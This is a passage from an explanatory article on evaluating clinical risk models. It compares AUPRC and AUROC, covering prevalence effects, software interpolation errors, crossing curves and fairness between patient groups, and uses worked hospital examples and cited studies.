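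| (Average precision − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence) | 0.84 | 0.43 |

The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, but at the lower prevalence the ratio is five times as high and the other method's score is half as high. Rescaling shows how far a model is from chance in one population. To compare performance across populations, researchers need to recalculate precision at a common prevalence.

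### The region no model can reach

Boyd and colleagues proved that some combinations of precision and recall are impossible. Suppose a dataset has 100 events and 200 non-events. A recall of 50% with a precision of 20% means 50 true positives and 200 false positives, which uses up every non-event. A recall of 60% with the same precision would need 240 false positives, and there are only 200. In general, with prevalence π,

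precision ≥ (π × recall) / (1 − π + π × recall)

The worst possible ranking, with every non-event above every event, lies exactly on this limit. The area below it is the lowest AUPRC that any model can have:

minimum AUPRC = 1 + (1 − π) × ln(1 − π) / π

The lowest possible AUPRC is 0.31 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.05 at 10% and 0.005 at 1%. This minimum is too small to matter much for a rare outcome, but it matters more when researchers average AUPRC over several outcomes, or over cross-validation folds, with different prevalences. An AUPRC of 0.4 is worse than chance for an outcome that affects half of patients and reasonably high for one that affects 5%, but both count the same in a plain average.

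Boyd and colleagues therefore proposed a normalised area, which is 0 for the worst possible ranking and 1 for the best. Normalising reduces the effect of prevalence but does not remove it. The normalised area was 0.785 in their balanced test set and 0.316 in their original test set, a difference almost as large as that between the unnormalised areas.

### Swapping the labels

AUPRC also depends on which outcome counts as positive. A model that predicts death also predicts survival if you subtract each probability from one. AUROC is the same either way, because a pair of patients ranked correctly by risk of death is also ranked correctly by chance of survival. Precision and recall change, because they then measure how well the model identifies survivors instead of deaths.

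| Average precision | Event is positive | Non-event is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.326 | 0.994 |
| Model B | 0.042 | 0.997 |
| Chance level | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Swapping the labels makes both models look almost perfect and reverses their ranking. Model B now scores higher because its low-risk group contains only 10 events, compared with 60 for model A. A published AUPRC of 0.99 for a rare outcome may therefore mean only that the software treated the common class as positive. Readers can check whether the chance level equals the prevalence of the rare outcome, as it should.

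### Why straight lines overstate the area

To calculate an area from a set of points, software has to join them. Straight lines are correct for a ROC curve, because a user could reach any point on the line by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, showed that straight lines are wrong for a precision-recall curve. Between two thresholds, true positives and false positives each increase at a steady rate, but precision does not, because it is a ratio.

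Their example has 20 events and 2,000 non-events. One threshold gives 5 true positives and 5 false positives, and the next gives 10 and 30, so each extra true positive comes with five extra false positives.

| True positives | False positives | Precision | Precision on a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 6 | 10 | 37.5% | 45% |
| 7 | 15 | 31.8% | 40% |
| 8 | 20 | 28.6% | 35% |
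| 9 | 25 | 26.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 25.0% | 25% |

Between two points, precision falls quickly at first and then levels off, so the true curve lies below the straight line joining them. The error grows when the points are far apart and there are many false positives. In another example from the same paper, with 433 events and 56,164 non-events, the model has a single point at a recall of 2% and a precision of 100%. The correct area is 0.031, but straight lines give 0.50.

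Model A has the same problem. After the 40 events in its high-risk group, each further event comes with about 165 false positives on average. Precision drops from 80% to about 19% by the 41st event, but a straight line from the 40th event to the end of the curve would give 79%.

### How software differs

Another difficulty is that precision is undefined (0/0) at the left end of the curve, where the model flags nobody. Some software fills this gap by starting every curve at a precision of 100%. The next table shows the effect of combining this starting point with straight lines between points, and includes a useless model that gives every patient the same probability.

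| | Steps (average precision) | Correct curved interpolation | Straight lines starting at 100% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.326 | 0.336 | 0.603 |
| Model B | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.473 |
| Same probability for everyone | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.505 |

If straight lines connect the points, the useless model has a higher AUPRC than model B. The useless model's curve has only one real point, at 100% recall and 1% precision, and the area under the line from the artificial starting point to that point is about half of the plot.

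In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) compared ten tools that they estimate researchers have used in more than 3,000 published studies. Scikit-learn and yardstick have options that join the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines and start the curve at 100% precision, although both also offer average precision. PerfMeas breaks ties between patients by their order in the input file, so listing patients with the event first inflates the AUPRC of a model with many ties.

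Chen and colleagues ran all ten tools on a classifier that labels immune cells and got six different AUPRC values, from 0.416 to 0.684. They then re-scored 13 teams from a competition to predict premature rupture of the membranes in pregnancy. One team came first, tenth or last, depending on the tool and its settings. Most of the tools gave identical values for AUROC.

The choice of method matters little when a model gives nearly every patient a different probability. In a simulated dataset with 100 events among 10,000 cases, Baygin and colleagues calculated an AUPRC of 0.354 using average precision and 0.353 by joining the points on the curve with straight lines. After they rounded the scores to seven distinct values, average precision gave 0.230 and straight lines gave 0.412. Rounding made the model less informative, so average precision fell, but the straight-line area rose. Clinical scores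 that add up a few points per risk factor have the same problem because they take few distinct values. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2016), in *Precrec*, add that small samples and heavy class imbalance can also leave wide gaps between points on the curve.

Chen and colleagues advise against joining points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines. They ask researchers to name the software tool, its version and the method it uses to calculate AUPRC. Where possible, they recommend reporting both average precision and an area based on curved interpolation.

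### Precision-recall-gain curves

Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, argue that these problems come from the scale of the plot. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean, whereas AUPRC takes an ordinary average of precision. Flach and Kull consider that average unjustified and propose plotting two rescaled quantities instead:

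precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (recall − π) / ((1 − π) × recall)

Precision gain is 0 when precision equals the prevalence and 1 when precision is 100%, and recall gain is scaled the same way. Flach and Kull chose the prevalence as the zero point because flagging everyone gives a precision equal to the prevalence and a recall of 100%, and any model with precision or recall below the prevalence has a lower F1 score than flagging everyone. On a plot of precision gain against recall gain, flagging everyone is always in the bottom right corner, and straight lines interpolate correctly between points. The area under this curve is related to the expected F1 score, under a particular assumption about how users spread their thresholds. In experiments on public datasets, Flach and Kull showed that ordinary AUPRC can favour models with a lower expected F1 score.

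The new curve still depends on prevalence because recall gain does. Precision gain doesn't, since it simplifies to 1 − (false positive rate / sensitivity). At a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 2% gives a recall gain of 0.51, and a recall of 10% gives 0.91. About half of the horizontal axis therefore covers recalls between 1% and 2%. In the hospital with 100 events, the area under that half of the curve depends on how many non-events the model ranks above its second-highest-ranked event.

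Sutariya and Petersen found a further problem when they programmed the measure. The area starts at a recall gain of 0, where recall equals the prevalence, but the curve may not extend that far to the left. If the top-ranked patient has the event, the curve starts at a recall of at least 1 / (number of events). It can reach the prevalence only if the number of events squared is at least the number of patients. A study of 1,000 patients with 10 events doesn't meet this condition, because the curve starts at a recall of 10% or more and the prevalence is 1%. The area can be calculated if the top-ranked patient is a non-event, so a model that makes this mistake may get a value when a better model doesn't.

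Ties make this worse. The first points for models A and B are at recalls of 40% and 90%, so neither has a defined area at a prevalence of 1%. Sutariya and Petersen propose measuring the area only above a chosen recall gain. Including both models would require starting the area at a recall of 90%, which would leave out the 40 events that model A identifies with a precision of 80%.

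## Why do AUROC and AUPRC sometimes prefer different models?

In the hospital with 10,000 patients, model B has the higher AUROC (0.85 against 0.70) and model A has the higher AUPRC (0.33 against 0.04). Both metrics are calculated from the same two rankings of patients. The results differ because each model is better in a different part of the list, and the metrics weight those parts differently.

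The table shows how many of the 100 events each model finds when the hospital flags patients in descending order of predicted probability, breaking ties at random.

| Patients flagged | Events found by A | Events found by B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 2 | 80% | 4.5% |
| 400 | 42 | 18 | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| 1,020 | 46 | 46 | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 2,000 | 52 | 90 | 2.6% | 4.5% |
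| 5,000 | 70 | 94 | 1.4% | 1.9% |

### The curves must cross

Each threshold produces one two-by-two table, which gives one point on the ROC curve and one on the precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich used this link to prove that, on a fixed set of patients, one model's ROC curve dominates another's (is never below it) exactly when the same is true of their precision-recall curves.

Two models with the same recall have the same number of true positives. The one with fewer false positives therefore has both a lower false positive rate and higher precision, so ranking the models by either one at that recall gives the same result.

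If one model dominates another, its AUROC and AUPRC are both at least as large as the other model's. The two metrics can therefore rank models in opposite orders only if the curves cross. Even then, the metrics may agree, because one model may have the larger area in both plots.

The theorem holds only when the areas are calculated correctly. Model B dominates the useless model that gives everyone the same probability, but joining precision-recall points with straight lines gave model B the lower AUPRC. Average precision can also depart slightly from the theorem when many patients have the same predicted probability, because it gives every event in a tied group the precision at the end of the group.

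Davis and Goadrich give an example of crossing curves with 20 events and 2,000 non-events. One ranking, which places over half of the events near the top, has an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514. The other has a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an AUPRC of 0.038. They used the example to show that training a model to maximise AUROC doesn't necessarily maximise AUPRC.

### Ranking by true risk is best on both metrics

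*Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (Chang, 2026) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that ranking patients by their true risk gives the highest possible sensitivity at every false positive rate. If a hospital can accept a fixed number of false positives, it will find the most events by first flagging the patients with the most expected events per expected false positive, and those are the patients at highest risk.

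Ranking patients by true risk therefore gives an ROC curve at least as high as any other ranking's at every point. By Davis and Goadrich's theorem, the same holds for its precision-recall curve, so this ranking maximises both AUROC and AUPRC. The two metrics can prefer different models only when neither model ranks patients this way.

True risk here means the probability of the event given all the predictors that either model uses. Models A and B are both calibrated, and each may make the best possible use of its own predictors. But because their curves cross, a model that used both sets of predictors well would rank patients better than either.

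At the point where the two models tie, even a crude combination of them does better than either alone. Suppose the hospital tosses a coin for each patient, using model A if it lands heads and model B if it lands tails, and flags the patient if that model puts them in its high-risk group. It would flag about 1,025 patients and find about 65 events, compared with 46 for either model alone. When the two metrics disagree, a developer should therefore consider combining the models before choosing between them, although curves may also cross by chance in a small dataset.

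### How curves come to cross

Two models' ROC curves don't cross if the models differ only in how far apart they score patients with and without the event. *Density-Ratio Rescoring for Imbalanced Classification Using Raking Duals and Classifier Scores* (2026) considers scores that follow normal distributions with the same spread in both groups. Increasing the distance between the two means raises the whole ROC curve, so AUROC and AUPRC both increase.

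Two models' ROC curves can cross when their risk scores have different spreads. *A relationship between the incremental values of area under the ROC curve* (Zhou, Zhe and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical risk scores. Among non-events, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among events, the first has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 2, and the second has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Because of its wider spread, the first score ranks more events at the very top but also more at the bottom. At a prevalence of 5%, its AUROC is 0.007 lower than the second score's, but its average precision is 0.096 higher.

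A predictor can also be informative at one end of its range and misleading at the other. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Threshold-free Prospective Prediction Accuracy Measure for Censored Time to Event Data*, simulated a score for which risk was lowest near the middle, higher at very low values and highest at very high values. Ranking patients from the highest value to the lowest correctly put many events at the top, but it also put patients with very low values below safer patients in the middle. When 5% of patients had the event, this score had an average precision of 0.364, versus 0.266 for a second score for which risk rose steadily, but AUROC ranked the second score higher. Body temperature has a similar pattern in sepsis, where it may be unusually high or low.

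Leaving out an interaction between predictors can have the same effect. *Is the new model better?* (2020), a preprint of the paper by Zhou and colleagues, examines what happens when developers add a second marker to a model. In one scenario, risk increases with

first marker + 0.8 × second marker − 0.5 × first marker × second marker

where both markers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second marker raises risk in most patients, but lowers it in those whose first marker is above 1.6. A model that includes both markers but not their product misses this reversal, so it puts many of the highest-risk patients in the wrong order. At a prevalence of 1%, adding the second marker raised AUROC by about 0.06 but lowered average precision by 0.072. With an interaction of +0.2 instead of −0.5, AUROC rose by the same amount and average precision rose by 0.33.

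The preprint covers 3,200 such scenarios at five prevalences from 1% to 50%. Adding the marker lowered AUROC in 29 of them and average precision in 389, so the metrics disagreed in at least 360. They never disagreed when there was no interaction, which meant the two-marker model was correct. These counts depend on the marker effects the researchers chose, so they don't show how often the metrics disagree in practice.

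### How each metric weights false positives

McDermott and colleagues express both areas as averages over the patients with the event. Set the threshold at each of these patients in turn, record the false positive rate, and take the mean:

AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

AUPRC is the average precision at the same thresholds. Precision is one minus the share of flagged patients who are non-events. Dividing the number of false positives, false positive rate × (1 − π) × N, by the number of patients flagged, share flagged × N, gives

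precision = 1 − (1 − π) × false positive rate / share flagged

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (false positive rate / share flagged)

The earlier list of five patients (event, non-event, event, non-event, non-event) provides a check. At the two events, the false positive rates are 0 and 1/3, and the shares of patients flagged are 1/5 and 3/5. AUROC is 1 − (0 + 1/3) / 2, or 0.83. AUPRC is 1 − 3/5 × (0 + 5/9) / 2, also 0.83.

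The factor 1 − π is the same for all models tested on the same patients, so the metrics can rank them differently only because AUPRC divides by the share of patients flagged. In the hospital, one more false positive raises the false positive rate by 1/9,900 at any threshold. It lowers precision from 80% to 78.4% if model A has flagged 50 patients, but only from 4.500% to 4.498% if model B has flagged 2,000.

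Comparing the models at the same recall shows how much this matters.

| | Patients flagged by A | Patients flagged by B | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To find 40 events | 50 | 889 | 80% | 4.5% |
| To find 90 events | 8,342 | 2,000 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

If the hospital wants to find 40 events, Model A produces 839 fewer false positives than Model B, and its precision is 75.5 percentage points higher. If the hospital wants to find 90, Model B produces 6,342 fewer false positives than Model A, but its precision is only 3.4 points higher.

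Zhou and colleagues derive a formula for this difference in weighting. At any given recall, the difference in precision between two models equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by a weight, which can be written as

weight = (1 − π) / (π × recall) × precision of one model × precision of the other

For models A and B, the weight is 8.9 at a recall of 40% and 0.05 at a recall of 90%. In AUROC, the weight is 1 at every recall.

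The curves cross at a recall of about 46%. Splitting each area at that point shows where model A gains or loses. The AUPRC figures use the correct curved interpolation.

| Model A's area minus model B's | Recall below 46% | Recall above 46% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | +0.019 | −0.173 | −0.154 |
| AUPRC | +0.307 | −0.013 | +0.294 |

Model A scores higher on both metrics in the first part, and model B does in the second. AUROC's total comes mostly from the second part, while AUPRC's comes almost entirely from the first.

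### Does a correction near the top always count for more?

McDermott and colleagues also studied the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. They define a mistake as a non-event ranked immediately above an event, and a correction as swapping the two. A correction puts one more pair in the right order, so it raises AUROC by 1 / (events × non-events) wherever it occurs. In the hospital, this is 1/990,000. In most useful rankings, a correction raises AUPRC more if it occurs higher in the list. Their second theorem states that this is always true, but some useful rankings are exceptions.

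Suppose a non-event is at rank k and the event below it, at rank k + 1, is the m-th event from the top. Precision at that event is m / (k + 1) before the swap and m / k afterwards. Precision at every other event stays the same, so

gain in average precision = m / (k × (k + 1)) / number of events

The gain in AUPRC from correcting a mistake depends on both its rank and m, the number of events found so far. For example, a list of 21 patients might have ten non-events at the top, then nine events, one non-event and one event. This list contains two mistakes, at ranks 10–11 and 20–21, where a non-event is directly above an event.

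| | Upper mistake | Lower mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the non-event (k) | 10 | 20 |
| Events found, including this one (m) | 1 | 10 |
| Gain in AUROC | 0.0091 | 0.0091 |
| Gain in average precision | 0.0009 | 0.0024 |

The lower correction raises average precision 2.6 times as much as the upper one, which contradicts the theorem.

The error is that McDermott and colleagues' proof ignores how the swap changes the share of patients flagged. They correctly note that the swap removes one false positive at the event's threshold, and that AUPRC divides false positives by the share flagged. They conclude that the gain is proportional to one over that share. But the swap also moves the event up one place, so the number flagged at its threshold falls from k + 1 to k. If the number had stayed at k + 1, precision at the event would have risen by 1 / (k + 1), which always gets smaller further down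 the list. The actual rise is m / k times as large, where m / k is the precision after the swap.

The exception holds even without average precision. McDermott and colleagues calculate precision from only the patients ranked strictly above the event. By that definition, the upper correction leaves AUPRC unchanged because there are no events above it, while the lower correction still raises AUPRC.

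The theorem does hold for any two mistakes if precision is at least as high after the upper correction as after the lower one. A lower correction can raise AUPRC more only if precision rises proportionally faster than rank. In the list of 21 patients, precision rises from 10% to 50% while the rank doubles. Such a rise requires a block of non-events at the top of the list with many events just below it. A model might produce such a list if it gave the highest scores to patients with a harmless but permanent abnormality in their blood tests.

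Precision usually falls as you move down a useful model's list, so correcting a mistake near the top can raise average precision far more than correcting one lower down. Suppose the ties in model A were broken so that its 40th event was at rank 50 and its 52nd at rank 2,001, each just below a non-event. Swapping the 40th event with the non-event above it would raise average precision about 1,250 times as much as doing the same for the 52nd. McDermott and colleagues use the theorem to argue that AUPRC can favour patient groups in which the event is more common.

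### What prevalence changes

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the metrics should depend more on which mistakes matter than on class imbalance. If the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, changing the prevalence does not affect whether two models' curves cross, but it does change how much weight AUPRC gives to each part of the curves. Prevalence can therefore determine whether the metrics disagree.

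For example, if prevalence rose while the sensitivities and false positive rates of models A and B stayed the same, model B would overtake model A on average precision at a prevalence of about 21%. Above that level, both metrics would favour model B. When events are more common, average precision depends less on the false positives in model B's large high-risk group and more on the events that model A misses.

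Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with their two hypothetical scores. The scores' AUROCs differed by 0.007 at prevalences of 20%, 5% and 1%, while the difference in average precision grew as events became rarer. In the preprint's scenarios with an added marker, both metrics always improved at a prevalence of 50%. At 1%, the changes in the two metrics were negatively correlated, so a larger gain in one tended to come with a smaller gain, or a loss, in the other.

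### Two comparisons in childhood cancer survivors

Zhou and colleagues began studying the problem because of two models that predict acute ovarian failure after childhood cancer treatment. One uses the radiation dose prescribed to the abdomen and pelvis, which is recorded in the patient's chart. The other uses the dose that reached the ovaries, which specialists have to estimate. The researchers tested both models on 875 survivors, 50 of whom had ovarian failure.

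| | Prescribed-dose model | Ovarian-dose model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Average precision | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of at least 50% | 13 | 37 |
| Events among those patients | 6 (46%) | 30 (81%) |

The ovarian-dose model has a lower AUROC than the prescribed-dose model but a much higher average precision, so whether estimating the ovarian dose seems worth the expense depends on the metric. The ovarian-dose model separated patients less well only around the lowest-scoring tenth of events, or about five people. In the AUROC, these five could outweigh the improvement for the other 45 because most events already ranked near the top, where there was little room to reduce the false positive rate, while an event near the bottom can fall behind a much larger share of the non-events.

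In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the same model did better on both metrics, but the metrics gave different impressions of how much better it was. The study compared two scores for predicting heart failure in 11,457 people who had survived at least five years after childhood cancer, 248 of whom developed heart failure. The simple score used age at diagnosis, sex, whether the patient had received chest radiotherapy, and whether they had received a particular chemotherapy drug. The heart-dose score replaced the two yes-or-no treatment questions with the radiation dose to the heart and the total dose of the drug.

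| | Simple score | Heart-dose score | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 years after diagnosis, event rate 1.3%** | | | |
| Average precision | 0.039 | 0.077 | ratio 1.96 (1.41 to 2.88) |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.82 | difference 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) |
| **35 years after diagnosis, event rate 4.7%** | | | |
| Average precision | 0.079 | 0.114 | ratio 1.45 (1.26 to 1.70) |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.82 | difference 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.03) |

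At 20 years, average precision nearly doubled while AUROC rose by only 0.03. Part of this contrast comes from reporting one change as a ratio and the other as a difference. The absolute rise in average precision was 0.038, not much larger than the rise in AUROC. At 35 years, the confidence interval for AUROC is compatible with no improvement, but the one for average precision is not. This is harder to explain by how the changes were reported. It would be expected if the dose information mainly helped to identify the patients at highest risk.

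Yuan and colleagues argue that AUPRC is the better metric for screening, provided the heart-dose score is better at finding high-risk patients. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, because they assume a low threshold at which missed cases matter most. We can't settle this disagreement with the heart failure data, because researchers developed both scores on the same cohort and the main evidence that the heart-dose score is much better is its higher AUPRC.

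## Does selecting by AUPRC disadvantage patient groups with fewer events?

It can, because patients from a group with more events fill most of the top of the ranking, where improvements usually raise AUPRC the most. McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that developers shouldn't select models by AUPRC when fairness between patient groups matters.

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 patients include 2,000 older patients, 90 of whom have the event, and 8,000 younger patients, 10 of whom do. Suppose also that model B uses only age group, so its high-risk group is the older patients and its low-risk group is the younger ones. The developer can add a blood test for one age group but not both. In either group, the test is positive in half the patients with the event and 10% of those without it.

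| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Model B | 0.854 | 0.042 |
| Model B with the test in older patients | 0.888 | 0.107 |
| Model B with the test in younger patients | 0.870 | 0.043 |

The test works equally well in both groups, raising AUROC within each from 0.50 to 0.70. Testing older patients, who have more of the events, raises overall AUROC about twice as much as testing younger patients, and average precision 55 times as much. When older patients are tested, 45 events fall among the 236 highest-ranked patients, a precision of 19%. When younger patients are tested, those with events still rank below all 2,000 older patients, where precision is under 5% however good the test is.

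The metrics can also lead to different choices. Suppose the younger patients' test were positive in all ten patients with the event and, as before, in only 10% of the others. AUROC would rise to 0.890, slightly higher than with the weaker test in older patients, but average precision would reach only 0.044. Selecting by AUPRC instead of AUROC would therefore lead a developer to choose the mediocre test for older patients over the excellent test for younger patients.

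### The theorem about two groups

McDermott and colleagues' third theorem, like their second, is about small corrections that swap a non-event with the event ranked directly below it. There are two groups of patients, A and B, and the model is calibrated in group A. As the prevalence in group A tends to zero while group B stays the same, the probability that the correction with the largest gain in AUPRC swaps two patients from group B tends to 1.

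The proof starts from the second theorem, that a correction higher in the list always raises AUPRC more, which has exceptions. It then uses calibration to limit how many patients in the low-prevalence group can have high predicted probabilities:

share of the group with a predicted probability above t ≤ prevalence in the group / t

If the prevalence in a patient group is 1%, at most 2% of the group can have a predicted probability above 50%. As the prevalence falls, the share of the group near the top of the list shrinks toward zero.

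The conclusion holds even without the second theorem, provided the model makes at least one mistake. The number of patients is fixed, so a group whose prevalence tends to zero will almost certainly have no events. Its predicted probabilities also shrink until its patients rank below every event in the other group. Any remaining mistake must then be between two patients in the other group.

But the same is true of a correction chosen at random or to raise AUROC, so the two metrics don't differ in the limit the theorem describes. The case against AUPRC depends on what happens when the low-prevalence group still has some events, as the younger patients do, and the theorem doesn't apply there. If a few younger patients carried a mutation that made the event very likely, a good model would rank them at the top, which would raise its AUPRC.

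### Simulated groups

McDermott and colleagues also ran simulations with two equally large groups, one with a prevalence of 5% and the other 1%. The starting AUROC was about 0.85, and they repeated each simulation on 20 randomly sampled datasets.

In the first procedure, each group had 200 patients, and the researchers corrected one mistake at a time for 50 steps. To optimise AUROC, they picked mistakes at random, since every correction raises it equally. To optimise AUPRC, they always corrected the mistake with the highest score. Optimising AUPRC raised AUROC more in the high-prevalence group, whereas optimising AUROC improved both groups about equally. However, the researchers assumed, rather than calculated, that correcting the highest-scoring mistake raises AUPRC most, so the result partly follows from the set-up.

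The second procedure is more realistic because a change can make the model worse for some patients. Each group had 100 patients. At each of 25 steps, the researchers generated several random reorderings, moving no patient more than three places, and kept the one with the best overall AUROC or AUPRC. Optimising AUROC raised AUROC in both groups, but optimising AUPRC lowered it in the low-prevalence group.

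At a prevalence of 1%, a group of 100 patients has one event. AUROC in that group depends on where the model ranks that one patient, and the 20 datasets together contain 20 patients with events in the group. The simulation shows that optimising AUPRC can worsen the ranking within a group that has very few events. The effect could be much weaker at a hospital with 100 events in the smaller group, because more of those patients would be near the top of the overall ranking.

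### Four real datasets

For their tests on real data, McDermott and colleagues split each of four public datasets once by sex and once by race, which gave eight comparisons. They made the two groups in each comparison equal in size.

| Dataset and outcome | Groups | Higher prevalence | Lower prevalence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult: income above $50,000 | Sex | 30.1% | 10.7% | 2.8 |
| | Race | 24.6% | 12.2% | 2.0 |
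| mimic: death in hospital after intensive care admission | Race | 13.9% | 9.3% | 1.5 |
| | Sex | 12.5% | 11.9% | 1.1 |
| compas: reoffending within two years | Sex | 52.0% | 39.4% | 1.3 |
| | Race | 55.4% | 42.3% | 1.3 |
| lsac: passing the bar exam | Race | 96.5% | 77.2% | 1.3 |
| | Sex | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.0 |

For each comparison, they used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to train models that weighted the two groups differently. They measured each model's overall AUROC and AUPRC on one part of the data. On another part, they measured the AUROC gap, meaning AUROC in the higher-prevalence group minus AUROC in the lower-prevalence group. If AUPRC favours the higher-prevalence group, the gap should correlate more strongly with overall AUPRC than with overall AUROC.

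The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences. Where the prevalences differed more, the gap between groups was more strongly correlated with AUPRC, as predicted. Across the eight comparisons, this extra advantage for the higher-prevalence group tended to be larger when the difference in prevalence was larger (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002).

That correlation is strong, but it rests on eight points from four datasets, and the two comparisons from each dataset aren't independent. It also depends on whether the difference in prevalence is expressed as a ratio, as McDermott and colleagues plotted it, or in percentage points. The bar exam comparison by race ranks sixth of the eight by ratio but second by percentage points. None of the outcomes is rare, since the lowest prevalence is 9.3%, and only the MIMIC data are clinical. The correlations measure how consistently AUPRC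 favours a group, not how much worse the selected model would be for the other group.

Researchers have since mostly cited the argument instead of testing it. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, cites McDermott and colleagues for the view that neither metric is always preferable for rare events. Others still select by AUPRC, including *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, which used it as the primary metric because few ward patients deteriorated, and then analysed performance by sex, race, ethnicity and age. No one seems to have tested whether selecting by AUROC would have produced a fairer model for a rare clinical outcome.

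### When favouring the high-risk group is unfair

If the hospital has 236 places in a prevention programme and wants to prevent as many events as possible, it should choose the test for older patients. With that test, the 236 patients at highest risk have 45 events. With model B, the excellent test for younger patients, the hospital would still fill all 236 places with older patients, but they would have only about 11 events because model B can't tell older patients apart. The model with the higher AUPRC therefore suits the hospital's aim, assuming that the programme prevents the same share of events in both groups.

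The hospital might instead want each group to benefit. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) proposes that each group's share of the selected patients should match its share of the events. Younger patients have 10 of the 100 events, so they would get 10% of the places. The paper shows that this requirement generally conflicts with ranking patients by true risk, even if the model is calibrated and has the same AUROC in every group. Selecting by AUROC therefore doesn't ensure fair access. For example, model B has a higher AUROC than model A, but flagging its high-risk group would exclude every younger patient.

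A model's performance within a group can still affect who gets help. In the same paper, a depression model tested on national registry data had AUROCs from 0.6 to 0.75 in different groups. People in groups with higher AUROCs tended to have more extreme predicted risks, so a service that started with the highest risks would select people from those groups earlier. If selecting by AUPRC produces a model that discriminates poorly in a low-prevalence group, the people in that group who will have the event may wait longer for help.

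McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when a scarce resource has to benefit several groups, although they accept that the top of the risk ranking matters most then. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as when choosing molecules for drug trials. A hospital that wants to reserve places for each group could address the problem more directly by counting the events each model finds within each group's share of places.

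Low recorded prevalence can result from unequal care. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) describe an American model that used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the costs didn't account for their poorer access to care. If doctors miss more cases in one group, its recorded prevalence will be too low, and selecting by AUPRC could add to the disadvantage. AUROC relies on the same records, so switching to it wouldn't correct them.

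### What results by group can show

An overall AUROC can hide poor discrimination within groups. Model B's AUROC is 0.85 overall but 0.50 among both older and younger patients. Of the 990,000 pairs used to calculate the overall AUROC, 719,100 consist of an older patient with the event and a younger patient without it, and model B ranks all of these correctly.

The reverse can happen too, because AUROCs calculated within groups leave out the pairs that compare one group with another. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposes measuring those pairs separately. Its model for predicting heart disease in 4,658 people from the Framingham study had an AUROC of 0.768 in both men and women. But men who developed heart disease ranked above women who didn't in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it ranked above men who didn't in only 73.7%. If a clinic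 treated people in order of predicted risk, women who needed treatment would be behind men who didn't more often than men who needed it would be behind women who didn't.

Groups with similar AUROCs can also have different error rates at a shared threshold. Sutariya and Petersen tested how well a chest X-ray model identified X-rays with no abnormality and found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups. The model's specificity at a single threshold did differ significantly between groups, because the same threshold corresponded to different points on their ROC curves.

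A difference in AUROC between groups isn't necessarily the model's fault. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports that AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.87 across age bands as the event rate rose from 27% to 60%. One possible reason is that older patients have more similar risk factors, which makes them harder to rank. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently in groups whose data differ.

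### Why AUPRC can't be compared between groups

Another problem is that AUPRC's chance level differs between the groups. If the hospital gave the original blood test to everyone, it would work equally well in both age groups, but its average precision would be over 30 times as high in older patients.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (chance level of AUPRC) | 0.045 | 0.00125 |
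| AUROC with the test | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average precision with the test | 0.118 | 0.004 |

Some researchers nevertheless treat such a difference as a measure of bias. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, measures fairness by the absolute difference in AUPRC between groups and tries to reduce it. In the hospital, that difference would be 0.114 if both groups had the test. Withdrawing the test from older patients would reduce it to 0.041. The model would then look fairer by this measure, even though older patients would be worse off and younger patients no better off.

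In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025), Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues advise developers to compare groups using metrics that don't depend on prevalence, or to adjust the metric for prevalence. They also note that differences caused by prevalence aren't necessarily unfair. Matos and colleagues, who reviewed 63 fairness metrics, recommend AUROC for comparing a model's discrimination across groups.

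AUPRC can still compare two models within the same group, because the prevalence is then the same for both. The excellent test for younger patients raises average precision in that group from 0.001 to 0.012, but raises overall average precision only from 0.042 to 0.044.

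## What does log-likelihood measure that ranking metrics cannot?

The log-likelihood measures how much probability a model gave to the outcomes that occurred. AUROC and AUPRC use only the order of the predictions, so neither can detect when every prediction is far too high or far too low.

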